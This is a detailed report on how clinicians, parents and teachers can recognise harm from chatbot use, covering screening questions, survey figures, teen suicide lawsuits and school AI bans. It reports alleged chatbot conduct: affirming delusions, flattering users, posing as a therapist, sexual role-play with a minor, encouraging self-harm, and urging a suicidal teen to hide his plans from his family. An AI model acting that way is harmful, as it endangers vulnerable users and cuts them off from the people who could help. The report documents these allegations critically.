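| What do you do less of since you started? | Friends, work or treatment that chatbot use may have displaced | Whether the chatbot or something else, such as depression, is the reason |
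| Have you tried to cut down? What is it like when you can't use it? | Impaired control and withdrawal symptoms | Much about control, if the patient has never tried to stop |
| Has it taken a different view from other people of something that matters to you? | A belief that the chatbot may be reinforcing | Whether the belief is a delusion |
| How sure are you of that, and what would change your mind? | How firmly the patient holds the belief | Whether the patient is hiding doubts or certainty |
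| Have you changed your medication, diet or treatment because of something it told you? | Missed doses, refused treatment and dangerous substitutions | Whether the patient would have done the same without it |
| Is there anyone you would not want to know about these conversations? | Secrecy, and perhaps fear of someone | Whether the reason is shame, a delusion or ordinary privacy |
| Have you talked to it about suicide, or about hurting yourself or someone else? What did it say? | That a standard risk assessment should follow at once | That a patient who says no is safe |

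The first few questions are factual, so even a patient without insight can answer them. It helps to ask about last night instead of a typical night, since people are poor at averaging their own habits. Torous wants clinicians to find out what time of day patients use chatbots as well as for how long. For someone with bipolar disorder, three hours of chatting in the afternoon is very different from three hours starting at two in the morning.

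The diagnosis partly determines which answers to the third question are worrying. Clinicians in a discussion group that Torous helps run gave several examples. A patient with OCD may ask a chatbot for reassurance, feel better for a while, and need to ask again. A patient with depression can go over the same painful thoughts with a chatbot for as long as they like. Someone with an eating disorder may ask whether a meal was acceptable and receive a kind answer that doesn't challenge the distorted belief. All these patients could sincerely say that the chatbot helps. A clinician who also asks whether they keep returning to the same subject, as Torous recommends, has a better chance of noticing the cycle.

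For delusions, the most useful question is probably the one about other people's views, which Hudon and colleagues word slightly differently. The patient can answer it without doubting the belief. Shah and Morrin's patient might have readily said that ChatGPT understood his awakening and his partner did not. The answer still needs careful interpretation, since the relatives may be wrong, and a new religious belief is not a delusion just because a chatbot affirms it. If the clinician asks the patient how sure they are as a percentage and records the answer, asking again at a later visit can show whether conviction has grown.

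Kahlon and colleagues add that clinicians should ask what the patient typed as well as what the chatbot concluded. The state of mind of the woman who hoped to reach her dead brother was clearer from her instructions to ChatGPT than from its replies. Patients may not remember their own words accurately. Torous would ask whether they are willing to share a transcript, while Brenner and colleagues say that clinicians should never demand one.

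Patients bring up chatbots when they disagree with a diagnosis. The psychiatrist Darlene King told ConsultantLive that some have informed her that ChatGPT has known them for two years and does not think they have schizophrenia. King can then go through the symptoms and earlier assessments with them, but a patient who does not mention the chatbot's opinion may simply stop taking the tablets. The question about medication also covers diet because of the man who replaced his table salt with sodium bromide.

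Hudon and colleagues insist that the last question does not replace the standard ones about suicide, which the clinician should ask whatever the patient says about AI. Their questions establish only whether a chatbot has played some part, for example because the patient turned to it in a crisis. If the patient says it has, the clinician should ask what it said. It may have urged the patient to call a helpline, or it may have seemed uncaring, as it did to three of the patients in Nigeria.

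Clinicians also need to write the answers down. Hudon and colleagues say that a note recording only that a patient "uses ChatGPT" is of little use. Their model entry gives the hours, the purpose, the effect on other relationships, and what the patient said about beliefs, treatment and self-harm. Because the entry records what the patient reports, a later reader should not take "reports no change in beliefs" to mean that someone examined the patient and found no delusion. If the Danish staff had kept notes like this on every patient, Olsen and colleagues could have counted chatbot users and compared those who were harmed with those who were not.

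Some patients will need more than one interview. Morrin and colleagues describe risk that builds over days or weeks, so a person who used ChatGPT for recipes in March may give very different answers in May. Clinicians should also follow up when a patient mentions a chatbot unprompted, which nobody did for the Danish student.

A much shorter screen covers only hours, secrecy and emotional reliance. It would fit into almost any appointment, and the 19-year-old who confided in Noah showed all three signs. However, he was guarded with his clinicians and might not have answered honestly. The screen would have missed the man with bromide poisoning, because bad information alone was enough to harm him. It might also have missed the woman who wanted to reach her brother, because she became psychotic within a couple of days. The three questions are best suited to detecting dependence and slow changes,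 and a question about medication would be a sensible fourth.

### Questions for a relative

The published guidance concentrates on the patient, but several case reports show how much a relative can add. A clinician can usually listen to a relative without revealing anything about the patient. It is best to see the relative alone and start with "What did you first notice, and when?" The clinician can then compare that date with the start of heavy chatbot use, a new drug, a bereavement or a run of sleepless nights. Asking first whether the patient is addicted to ChatGPT would invite a yes or no, and might focus the relative on the chatbot too early.

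The clinician can then ask the relative what the patient was like before, what he has stopped doing, which friends he still sees, and whether he is sleeping. The clinician can also ask how the relative knows about his sleep. A wife who says he is awake all night may have heard him typing at four in the morning, or may have gone to sleep at eleven and assumed it. Other useful topics are money, work, medication, and any messages to strangers or officials, which relatives often know about when the patient does not think them worth mentioning. Relatives can seldom say what the chatbot told him, and the clinician should not press them to guess.

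Clinicians should ask every relative some version of "What else was going on at the time?", because heavy chatbot use may have coincided with drug use, as it did for the 41-year-old freelancer. Relatives may not know about drug use, so clinicians can't rule it out just because relatives don't mention it.

The clinician should ask the relative whether the patient has talked about dying or about harming anyone, and whether anyone at home is afraid. The clinician can also ask what happened when she last brought up his chatbot use. If he replied that the chatbot had warned him about her, the clinician learns something about the delusion and has a reason to be careful about asking her to persuade him. If he laughed and put the phone away for the evening, that is mildly reassuring, but it shows little about what he believes.

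### Whether any of these tools has been validated

Kahlon and colleagues looked for validated screening questions about patients' AI use and found none, so there are no real figures for sensitivity (the share of harmed patients whom the questions flag) or specificity (the share of unharmed patients whom they do not flag). To get these figures, researchers would put a set of questions to a large group of patients and then have a clinician interview each patient without knowing their answers.

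Hudon and colleagues based the five subjects in their recent framework on a reading of the literature, without formally testing them on clinicians or patients. They say that the framework is neither a screening instrument nor a diagnostic tool, and that the first step should be to ask clinicians and patients whether it covers the right subjects. Brenner and colleagues call their recent framework conceptual and unvalidated.

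Dependence scales have the same weakness, as Diel and colleagues found. Some researchers report good reliability for a questionnaire, but reliability is a different property. Bernaerts and colleagues, for instance, used six questions, with total scores from 6 to 42, to measure how strong a working relationship people felt they had with a chatbot. Answers to the six questions were consistent enough with one another, with an internal consistency of 0.73 among the students and 0.83 among the public, out of a maximum of 1. People with higher scores also used chatbots somewhat more often. These results don't show that a high scorer is dependent or harmed. Most members of the public in the survey found their conversations helpful, and a strong bond with a chatbot may be part of the reason.

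The audit in Nigeria used questions adapted from a scale of anxiety about AI. They covered worries about learning to use AI, losing a job to it, and its ethics and effects on society. A person who believes that a chatbot has chosen him for a mission may have no anxiety about AI, so these questions could miss him. Clinicians should check what a questionnaire was designed to measure before using it, even if its title seems relevant.

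### What a positive answer means in a general practice and in a psychosis clinic

Even with a validated screen, a positive result would be more likely to be correct in clinics where chatbot-related harm is more common. Suppose that a set of questions had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and that chatbots were harming 2% of patients in a general practice and 20% of those in a psychosis clinic. These numbers are invented. The table shows the expected results if each clinic screened 1,000 patients.

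| | General practice (2% harmed) | Psychosis clinic (20% harmed) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmed patients | 20 | 200 |
| Harmed and flagged | 16 | 160 |
| Not harmed but flagged | 98 | 80 |
| Share of flagged patients who are harmed | 14% | 67% |
| Harmed but missed | 4 | 40 |

In the general practice, the questions would flag 114 patients, only 16 of whom had been harmed. The questions work as well there as in the psychosis clinic, but the practice has 980 unharmed patients, and wrongly flagging 10% of them adds 98 people. A doctor who told every flagged patient that a chatbot was making them ill would be wrong about six times in seven. Referring all of the flagged patients to a psychiatrist would be worse, because people with a real need would wait behind them.

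A positive result in general practice should therefore lead only to a longer conversation. Ten minutes with each of the 114 patients would take 19 hours. That may be acceptable for finding 16 people, but a practice could instead ask the longer set of questions only when there is another reason for concern, such as sudden insomnia, a stopped prescription or a worried call from a brother. If 10% of those patients were being harmed, 47% of the positive results would be correct. The others could still get simple advice. According to epocrates, the APA's guide for patients recommends checking what a chatbot says and limiting its use so that it does not replace sleep, work or seeing people. That advice does no harm to someone the questions flagged by mistake.

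In the psychosis clinic, two in three flagged patients would really be harmed, so staff would be right to act quickly on a positive answer by asking about medication and seeking a relative's account. But the screen would also wrongly flag 80 people. Some of them would be using a chatbot to understand their symptoms or feel less alone, as some of the Danish patients did, and restricting their use based on the screen alone would take that away for no good reason.

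A negative result is less reassuring in the psychosis clinic, where one in 19 patients who passed the screen would be harmed, than in general practice, where about one in 220 would be. The real gap is probably wider, because the example assumes that the questions work equally well in both places. Patients with psychosis more often lack insight, and some have reasons to hide what they believe. If sensitivity fell to 40% in the clinic, the screen would miss 120 of the 200 harmed patients, and one in seven of those who passed it would be harmed. Staff there should question relatives even when the patient says no, and ask the patient again at the next visit.

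## What can parents notice in teenagers, and what do they miss?

Parents often notice that a teenager has changed without connecting the change to a chatbot, and many do not know whether their teenager uses one. Those who do know may think it is just a homework tool.

### How many parents know

For Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, and one parent of each, in autumn 2025. Of the teenagers, 64% said they used chatbots, while 51% of the parents said their teenager did. Another 28% of parents were unsure, 18% said no, and 4% had not heard of chatbots.

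Each parent answered about a particular child who also answered, unlike in the Human Line Project's accounts. But McClain and colleagues published only the totals for each group, not how often a parent and child agreed. If every parent who said their teenager used chatbots was right, then about 13% of the teenagers used them without their parent knowing, which is one in five of the users. That share would be higher if any parents said yes about a teenager who did not use chatbots, so one in five is roughly the minimum, assuming the teenagers answered honestly.

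Parents seem to have been unsure more often than wrong. About 36% of the teenagers did not use chatbots, twice the share of parents who said their teenager did not, so possibly hardly any of those parents were mistaken. Unsure parents can ask, but 42% of all parents had never talked with their teenager about chatbots, while 54% had. *What parents say about their teen's AI use* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 43% of parents in households earning under $30,000 a year had talked about it, compared with 56% in those earning $75,000 or more.

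Parents who know that their teenager uses a chatbot may still not know what for. More than half of the teenagers had used one to look things up (57%) or for schoolwork (54%), so a parent who glanced at the screen would most likely see one of those uses. Far fewer had used one for casual conversation (16%) or for emotional support or advice (12%). Only 18% of parents would be comfortable with their teenager seeking emotional support from a chatbot, and 58% would not. A teenager who senses that disapproval has a reason to keep quiet about even harmless conversations.

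### Whom young people tell

In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 about using chatbots for mental health advice and whom they had told. They found that 19.2% had at some point asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. That is higher than Pew's 12%, probably in part because the sample included young adults, who did this most.

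Of those who had asked a chatbot for such advice, 63.3% had told no one, while 28.0% had told a friend and 16.4% had told a trusted adult, such as a parent, teacher or doctor. The remaining 20% or so had told someone but no trusted adult. Most of them had probably told a friend, though some may have told a brother or sister. Friends may know before parents do, and in many cases parents never find out. But a friend may know that a girl asks ChatGPT about her bad days without knowing that she is in danger.

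These percentages come from only about 184 users, so the figure for telling no one could easily be seven points too high or too low. More than 40% of the users were 18 or over, and some had presumably left home. McBain and colleagues found no sign that younger adolescents were more open than older ones, but they had only 23 users under 15 and would probably have missed a modest difference. Young people who had talked to a doctor about their mental health in the past six months were no more likely than others to have told anyone about the chatbot.

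Most of these young people did not think they were hiding a problem, since 91.7% rated the advice as helpful (66.7% "somewhat" and 25.0% "very"). McBain and colleagues warn that chatbots' flattery may have raised the ratings. This is plausible, because people in experiments by Cheng and colleagues preferred the chatbot that agreed with them. Much of the advice may also have been decent. Either way, when parents ask whether the chatbot is doing any harm, these young people will usually say no and believe it.

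### What the Setzer and Raine families saw

Sewell Setzer III, of Orlando, Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 at age 14. His mother, Megan Garcia, later sued the company behind Character.AI, its founders and Google.

His parents had noticed many changes. During 2023, according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*, he quit the junior varsity basketball team, his grades dropped, and he shut himself in his room. Garcia testified at the Senate Judiciary Committee's September 2025 hearing, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, that he had also lost interest in hiking, fishing and playing with his little brothers. The family found him a tutor and a therapist. Garcia's lawsuit states that the therapist saw him five times, diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and advised less time on social media, without knowing that he used Character.AI.

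Garcia had also asked him who he was talking to, after noticing that he was often absorbed in his phone. He told her it was "just an AI bot" and not a person, and Fortune reports that she felt relieved. His answer was true, and it ruled out the danger that most parents would have had in mind, a stranger online, so there seemed to be no need to ask more.

Megan Garcia discovered only after her son's death how involved he had been with a chatbot named after Daenerys Targaryen, a character in *Game of Thrones*. She alleges that chatbots on the service engaged him in sexual role-play, that one posed as a licensed psychotherapist, and that when he confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never told him to talk to a human who could help. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, Garcia (2025) said that her lawyers had reviewed his last messages but that she had not been allowed to see them, because the company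 claimed them as trade secrets.

The company asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit, arguing that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred it. The judge refused, according to the free-speech group FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle. The court then dismissed the case and gave both sides 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The allegations have not been tested at trial.

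Adam Raine's parents saw much less. He was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025, at home in Orange County, California. His father, Matthew, told the same Senate hearing that the death was "a complete shock". The family thought of ChatGPT as a study tool. Looking back, Matthew could name one change. He and Adam used to sit and talk in the hot tub several nights a week, but for the last 30 to 45 days Adam went in before or after him. Matthew assumed his son was angry with him.

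When Adam's parents got into his phone after his death, they expected to find cyberbullying or a dare gone wrong. Instead they found months of conversations with ChatGPT. The Public's Radio reports that he had confided his suicidal thoughts and plans in them. Matthew Raine alleges that the chatbot went from helping his son with homework to being his confidant, and then encouraged him to die. He also told senators that Adam had wanted to leave a sign in his room so that his family would find it and stop him, and that ChatGPT told him not to. If so, his parents lost the one sign they could hardly have misread. Adam's friends do not seem to have known either. He was well known for his pranks, and when they heard that he had died, they at first thought it was another one.

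The Raines sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. That day, the company published a blog post about safeguards it hoped to improve and wrote that its top priority was "making sure ChatGPT doesn’t make a hard moment worse" (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). A judge has since grouped the case with 12 others (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By July 2026 there were about two dozen such lawsuits, and Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, expected the litigation to last years. In August the court was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, so the Raines' allegations remain unproven.

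A third parent at the hearing, who had sued Character.AI's developer as Jane Doe, had more warning than the other two families. Her teenage son stopped leaving the house, became depressed and anxious, and did not want his parents to have his phone at night. He then began to harm himself and stopped eating and washing. The family had set screen-time limits and parental controls, and he had no social media accounts. When she first asked about his injuries, he said he had hurt himself only once. She found the conversations about six months later, and alleges that the chatbot had encouraged the self-harm and told him his parents would not care. Her son survived, and was living in a residential treatment centre when she testified.

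Garcia and Doe saw that their sons were unwell before they discovered what the chatbots had been telling the boys. Raine also noticed a change in his son, but found an ordinary explanation for it. All three were suing, and they described these signs after a catastrophe, when parents go back over any odd behavior they can remember. Parents whose sons withdrew for a few months and then recovered had no reason to testify. The cases show what parents can notice, but not how often the same signs are harmless.

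### Which warning signs have evidence behind them

At the hearing, Senator Richard Durbin asked what a caring parent should look for. Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist representing the APA, replied that some of the changes the parents had described would be signs of depression, but that other children might become irritable, agitated or reckless instead. He said any sudden change in mood or in how a child interacts with people was a reason to see a licensed professional. He did not name any sign specific to chatbot use.

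That is a sensible answer, because depression is common enough to coincide with chatbot use by chance. McBain and colleagues cite a rate of 18% among US adolescents. If 64% of teenagers used chatbots, and depression and chatbot use were unrelated, about one in nine teenagers would still be depressed and use one. So finding ChatGPT on a depressed daughter's phone doesn't show a parent that it caused her depression.

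The table lists four signs that advice to parents commonly mentions, from the most to the least specific to chatbots. The evidence for all four comes from individual cases and relatives' accounts. No good study yet shows how well any of them distinguishes harmed teenagers from others.

| Sign | Evidence of a link with chatbot use | Other common explanations | What makes it more worrying |
|---|---|---|---|
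| Distress when access is cut | Grief among users of the Soulmate app when it closed, and alleged searches for other devices in the Setzer case | A confiscated phone also cuts off friends, music and games | The teenager tries to get back to the chatbot in particular |
| Lost sleep | The 13-year-old who talked to a chatbot for five hours at night, and several adult cases | Homework, games, friends, worry, or the later hours that teenagers tend to keep | The chatbot is what keeps the teenager awake, or the teenager hardly sleeps and is not tired |
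| Lost interests and time alone | Isolation in 84% of the second-hand accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed, nearly all about adults | Depression, bullying, a break-up or a new hobby | Several interests go at once and nothing replaces them |
| Secrecy | Very little, since most young people who ask chatbots for advice tell no one | Embarrassment and an ordinary wish for privacy | A teenager who used to be open begins to guard the phone, especially at night |

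Distress at losing access is the best of the four for detecting dependence, because it can reveal impaired control, which observers usually cannot see. Garcia alleged that when she and her husband took Sewell's phone, he tried to sneak it back or looked for an old device, and that he once borrowed her computer for schoolwork and used it to open a new Character.AI account. A boy who only missed his friends would have had little reason to open that account. Doe's son attacked her when she took his phone. This is alarming but harder to interpret, because he was already very ill and losing the phone also cut him off from everything else on it.

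This sign appears only if somebody cuts off access, and it shows little about delusions or suicidal thoughts. Nobody had taken ChatGPT away from Adam Raine, as far as his father's testimony shows. A calm reaction is also weak reassurance if the teenager has another device. Just before the hearing, OpenAI promised controls that would let parents set "blackout hours" for ChatGPT, according to FOX 13's *Parents testify before Congress about the danger of artificial intelligence*. Blocking only the chatbot would be a fairer test than confiscating the phone, since any distress would then be about the chatbot.

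Lost sleep deserves attention whatever the cause. Many teenagers stay up late and are tired the next day, but one who sleeps three hours and is still full of energy and grand plans may be becoming manic and needs to see a doctor quickly. Parents are also less likely to notice lost sleep than they might expect, because a teenager typing in bed makes no noise. The 13-year-old had been messaging a chatbot for about three months before her parents took her phone.

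Withdrawal and lost interests are the easiest signs to notice, and both appeared in the Setzer and Doe cases. They are also classic symptoms of depression. In the adolescent study that Diel and colleagues cite, depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later depression. Garcia alleges the opposite order in her lawsuit, which states that her son first used the chatbot in April 2023 and was noticeably withdrawn by May or June. One case does not overturn the study's finding, though a chatbot may still have made him worse. Parents don't have to settle the cause before acting, because a teenager who has given up sport, friends and family within a few months needs help either way.

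Secrecy alone is a poor sign of harm. In McBain and colleagues' survey, most of the young people who had asked chatbots for advice had not disclosed it, and nearly all who had asked thought the advice had helped. A change in secrecy is a better sign, and parents are better placed than anyone to notice it. Doe's son had been close to his family and hugged her every night while she cooked, so his reluctance to give up his phone at bedtime was out of character.

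A teenager can be in serious danger even when the parents see none of these signs, as happened to the Raines. Parental alerts are meant for such cases, but they work only if the teenager uses a linked account.

### What a parent can ask

Garcia asked her son a good question. If a teenager answers, as he did, that it is only an AI, the parent can then ask what they talk about, whether the chatbot is more like homework, a game or a friend, and what it says when the teenager has had a bad day. Few parents could have known to ask this in 2023. Garcia now tells every paediatrician and therapist she meets about companion chatbots so that they can start screening for their use.

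The best time for the first conversation is before anything seems wrong, when the parent can be curious without sounding worried. Parents can easily adapt Saba's wording for clinicians: "Lots of people ask ChatGPT about things when they're feeling low. Have you ever?" Many parents disapprove of this use, so it may help to add that the teenager won't be in trouble for saying yes. The parent can then ask what was useful about it, because a teenager who has just explained why she likes the chatbot is more likely to admit that it sometimes says strange things.

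If the answers suggest more than occasional use, a parent can ask about matters of fact:

- When did you last talk to it, and how late did you stay up?
- What would a weekend without it be like?
- Is there something it agrees with you about that your friends or family don't?
- Has it ever told you not to tell us something, or said that we wouldn't understand?

The last question comes from the Raine and Doe cases, in which the parents allege that a chatbot discouraged their sons from letting the family know. It could make a teenager who is loyal to the chatbot defensive, so it probably belongs at the end of a conversation that has gone well. A refusal to answer is not evidence of harm, but it leaves the parent without information. The obvious alternative is to read the messages in secret, which could damage the teenager's trust.

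Parents should ask directly about suicide if a teenager seems hopeless, talks about being a burden or has begun to self-harm, even if they know little about chatbots. "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" is clearer than "You're not going to do anything silly, are you?", which encourages the teenager to say no. If the teenager says yes, or the parent does not believe a no, someone should stay with them while the parent gets help. In the United States, a parent or teenager can call or text 988 at any hour, and should contact emergency services if anyone is in immediate danger.

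A parent who takes a teenager to a doctor or therapist should mention the chatbot, including its name, the hours of use and anything the teenager has said about it. Sewell Setzer's therapist apparently never knew he was using one. Doe did tell a psychologist, who she says replied that a chatbot "isn't real". A parent who gets that reaction can describe the effects instead, such as lost sleep, self-harm or a boy no longer eating with his family. A clinician should take those seriously whatever they think of chatbots.

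## What can teachers and school staff notice?

Teachers are well placed to notice that a pupil is changing, but they seldom learn that a chatbot is involved. They look for chatbot use mainly in schoolwork, so they can miss a pupil who does their own work but spends half the night confiding in an AI companion, a chatbot that plays the part of a friend or partner.

### What a school sees that a home does not

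A teacher with a class of thirty 15-year-olds knows roughly how tired, moody and late with homework pupils of that age are in November, so she can tell when one pupil has become different from the rest. But if half the class is exhausted, exams are a more likely cause than a chatbot.

Schools also keep dated records of attendance and homework, so staff can check when a pupil began arriving late or stopped handing in work. Relatives usually have to reconstruct such dates from memory, often after a crisis. A school could have dated Sewell Setzer's falling grades and his departure from the basketball team fairly closely.

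Teachers also read what pupils write. An essay about a secret mission might be the first sign of a delusion that an adult sees, though it might equally be fiction. If a chatbot writes the essay, the teacher loses this chance to notice a problem.

Some of the harm that users describe would be visible at school. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers. People wrote that AI companions comforted them, but also replaced other people and disrupted their studies and social lives. Posts like these can't show how common the problem is, or whether any teacher noticed.

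In a secondary school, different staff members often see different signs. The English teacher sees a boy asleep at nine in the morning, the coach sees that he has stopped coming to practice, and the lunch supervisor sees him sitting alone. Each of them may be mildly concerned but have no reason to mention it to the others.

### Cheating is easier to suspect than attachment

A pupil who relies on a chatbot for schoolwork leaves evidence in the work, such as an essay far better than anything she writes in class. Emotional dependence leaves no comparable evidence, and few of the young people who ask chatbots for mental health advice tell a teacher or any other trusted adult. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that the share of young people who seek this advice from chatbots rose from 13.1% to 19.2% in a year.

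Teachers worry more about AI's effects on schoolwork, which they can see, than about students' emotional attachment to it, which is harder to see. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington non-profit that campaigns on digital rights, surveyed 806 teachers of grades 6–12 between June and August 2025. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) reports that 71% felt an added burden in working out whether students' work was their own. The same share worried that regular conversations with AI would weaken academic skills, while 39% worried about students forming an emotional connection with it.

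Few teachers have been trained to deal with forbidden AI use, and even fewer to respond to AI-related harm. Of the teachers surveyed, 18% had received training on how to detect AI-written work, 15% on what to do about forbidden use, and 11% on how to respond if they suspected that a student's AI use was damaging the student's well-being. The three topics teachers most wanted training to cover were using AI tools well, detecting AI-written work and dealing with forbidden use, rather than responding to harm.

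No one has shown that relying on a chatbot for schoolwork is an early stage of emotional dependence. *Kids Are Turning to AI Before Adults for Homework Help* (Prothero, 2026) describes a survey by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's use of technology. Nearly a quarter of 9- to 17-year-olds said they would take a schoolwork problem to a chatbot before a trusted adult. Daily users were more often lonely, but the survey could not establish whether chatbot use was a cause of the loneliness or a response to it.

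Using AI for schoolwork may still make a pupil's other troubles harder to notice. When a pupil stays after class to ask about quadratic equations, the teacher has a chance to see that he looks unwell. In the Center's survey, 38% of students said they would rather work with AI than with a teacher when they did not understand something, and half said using AI in class made them feel less connected to their teacher.

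### What the 42% figure means

The Center also surveyed 1,030 students in grades 9–12 and 1,018 parents. Of the students, 42% said that they or a friend had used AI for mental health support in the past school year. The figure was also 42% for using it as a friend or companion and for using it to escape from real life. It was 19% for romantic relationships.

None of these figures is the share of students who use AI in that way, because a student could truthfully say yes on account of one friend. Suppose that 5% of students used AI as a companion, that these users were scattered at random, and that every student knew the habits of ten friends. The chance that a student or at least one of those friends was a user would be 1 − 0.95¹¹, or about 43%. A true figure of 5% could therefore produce the survey's result, but so could a true figure close to 42% if hardly anyone knew what their friends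 did. Friends do hide this kind of use, so the true figure may be well above 5%, but we can't determine it from this question. Surveys that ask young people only about themselves are a better guide, and in the two described earlier, fewer than 20% reported using AI for emotional support or mental health advice.

Laird and colleagues found that 16% of students knew of a case, their own or someone else's, in which heavy personal use of a chatbot had hurt a student's studies. This figure also calls for caution, because dozens of those students could have been thinking of the same well-known case in their year group.

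Students were much more likely to report personal uses of AI if their school used it for many purposes. Around 60% of those students reported its use for each of support, companionship and escape, compared with around 25% of students whose schools used AI little or not at all. The same students answered both sets of questions, and a student who pays a lot of attention to AI will notice more of it both in class and among friends, so this gap doesn't show that AI in lessons leads pupils to confide in it.

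Of the students who had personal conversations with AI, 31% said they used a device, tool or software that their school had provided. Many of them may also use a phone, so this figure does not show what share of the conversations take place on school technology. The non-profit EDSAFE AI Alliance warns, in a report covered by Government Technology, that students increasingly use school-issued devices for emotional support and that school safety policies have not caught up.

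Students with a formal plan for a disability may deserve particular attention. They were more likely than other students to have conversations with AI (73% against 63%) and to do so at least weekly (50% against 30%). They often have a specialist teacher who knows them well and could ask about chatbots at an already scheduled meeting.

### What staff report, and what guidance tells them

Surveys suggest that many school staff have heard of pupils using chatbots emotionally, but they don't show that staff can tell which pupils are harmed. EMARKETER's *AI chatbots are becoming a go-to support tool for students* reports on a survey of 353 participants from US schools by Linewize, a digital safety company. In the survey, 60% of educators said that students were confiding in AI instead of in teachers, counsellors or parents, and 45% of school leaders had seen students become emotionally attached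 to a chatbot. Linewize sells software for monitoring pupils, so it benefits if schools are alarmed. As with the APA's figures for psychologists, it is unclear how many pupils each school leader had in mind.

According to Power 107's *Survey*, Arkansas State University surveyed 760 educators, who also said that students were turning to AI for emotional support. Half of the educators considered existing safeguards insufficient. Both surveys collected impressions without checking them against what pupils said.

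No published study has tested whether teachers correctly identify pupils whom chatbots are harming. As with screening questions for patients, a test would need a clinician to interview pupils without knowing which of them had worried their teachers. The clinician would also have to interview classmates the teachers had not named, to find out how many harmed pupils the teachers had missed.

In the meantime, guidance relies on signs that seem reasonable. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *AI Companions*, written for educators, lists five: pulling away from family and friends, giving up hobbies, changes in mood, falling grades, and preferring AI to people. A depressed pupil who had never used a chatbot could show the first four. The fifth is specific to AI, but a teacher will rarely see it unless the pupil talks about it. Common Sense Media's advice, as Government Technology reports it, is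 more useful here because it describes things a pupil might do in front of a teacher, such as speaking of an AI companion as a real friend or becoming upset when it is unavailable.

Pennsylvania also recommends an open, non-judgemental class discussion of what pupils would rather ask a bot than a person. This is probably the best idea in the guidance, because nobody has to confess anything and a pupil who is worried about a friend learns that the teacher won't laugh. Young users most often confide in friends, so a school that makes it easy for friends to speak up may learn more than one that relies on what teachers notice.

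### Whether the bans in New York and Los Angeles reduce harm or hide it

The two largest school districts in the United States restricted pupils' use of generative AI in September 2026. New York City announced a one-year moratorium up to eighth grade, which covers nearly 600,000 pupils, and banned companion chatbots in every grade (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). High schools may run limited trials of approved tools. Los Angeles went further and blocked generative AI for all of its roughly 378,000 students, but only on district-issued laptops and tablets. Students can still use AI on a personal device unless they sign in with a district profile (Dale, *LAUSD students barred from AI use*).

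The bans could reduce harm for a child whose only private screen is a school laptop. They could also do some good indirectly if pupils go back to asking teachers for help. But their effect may be limited. In the Center's survey, 31% of high school students who talk to AI about personal matters did so on school equipment. Most of the others presumably use devices that a school cannot block, and many of the 31% could switch to a phone. The figure covers grades 9–12, so it is weak evidence about New York's younger pupils, who are less likely to have a phone.

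Age limits set by the companies also apply on a phone at home. Character.AI announced on 30 October 2025 that it would bar teenagers from talking to its chatbots, according to Getting Smart's *What is the Role of School Counselors in the Age of AI?* (2025). A teenager can get around such a limit by lying about their age or switching to another service.

A ban might also hide harm. Pupils have less reason to mention a chatbot to a teacher if they think it is against the rules, and a teacher who asks about one may sound as if she is investigating an offence. But if no pupil has a legitimate reason to open a chatbot in class, a pupil who keeps trying will stand out. Which effect is stronger may depend on how the school explains the rule. It could tell pupils that the ban covers only school equipment and lessons, and that nobody will get into trouble for talking about what they do at home.

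It will be hard to find out what the bans achieve. Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) reports that New York officials admitted having little data on how much AI the city's schools were using, so there is no good baseline. A panel of educators, parents and others is due to report in April 2027, according to New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*. If teachers report fewer pupils attached to chatbots by then, it could be because fewer are attached or because more are hiding it. An anonymous survey of pupils, repeated during the year, would help to show which.

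### From a teacher's observation to a counsellor's conversation

Owen is a hypothetical 15-year-old at a large American high school. By late October he has fallen asleep in first-period English four times. He used to eat lunch with the same two boys but now spends the hour in the library. Then he hands in an essay that does not sound like him.

Owen's English teacher, Ms Reyes, notices the essay first because that is what she is trained to assess. She asks whether he used ChatGPT, and he truthfully says he used it for the outline. If she reports the essay to the assistant principal as cheating, Owen will get a zero and a warning, and the sleeping and the empty lunch table will not come up. This is probably where the route is most likely to fail, because the school will have followed its rules and everyone will think the matter is closed.

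Suppose Ms Reyes also writes down what she has seen, with dates, and asks the student's other teachers whether they have noticed anything. The maths teacher says he has missed six homework assignments since September. The coach says he left the cross-country team and gave no reason. Ms Reyes can now send the counsellor an account of how he has changed over eight weeks. She leaves out the word "addicted" because she does not know whether a chatbot is involved.

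The referral then joins a queue. Getting Smart gives a US average of about 376 students per school counsellor in 2023–24, while the American School Counselor Association recommends 250. It also describes a Californian middle school with more than 1,000 pupils and one counsellor, whose main duties included attendance. A note that reads "tired, quiet, missing homework" may wait for weeks behind referrals for pupils who are fighting or failing. Ms Reyes can make an earlier response more likely by saying which change worries her most and asking when the counsellor will follow up. If Owen had written or said anything about dying, she would have needed to walk him to the counsellor's office that day.

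When the counsellor sees Owen, the first question matters a lot. If the counsellor asked "Is AI causing you any problems?", Owen would say no and believe it. Instead, the counsellor asks what time he got to sleep last night and what he was doing before that. Owen says he was talking to someone called Juno until two. The counsellor asks who Juno is. Owen pauses, then says she is a character on an app. He says she is easier to talk to than his friends, who stopped inviting him to things over the summer.
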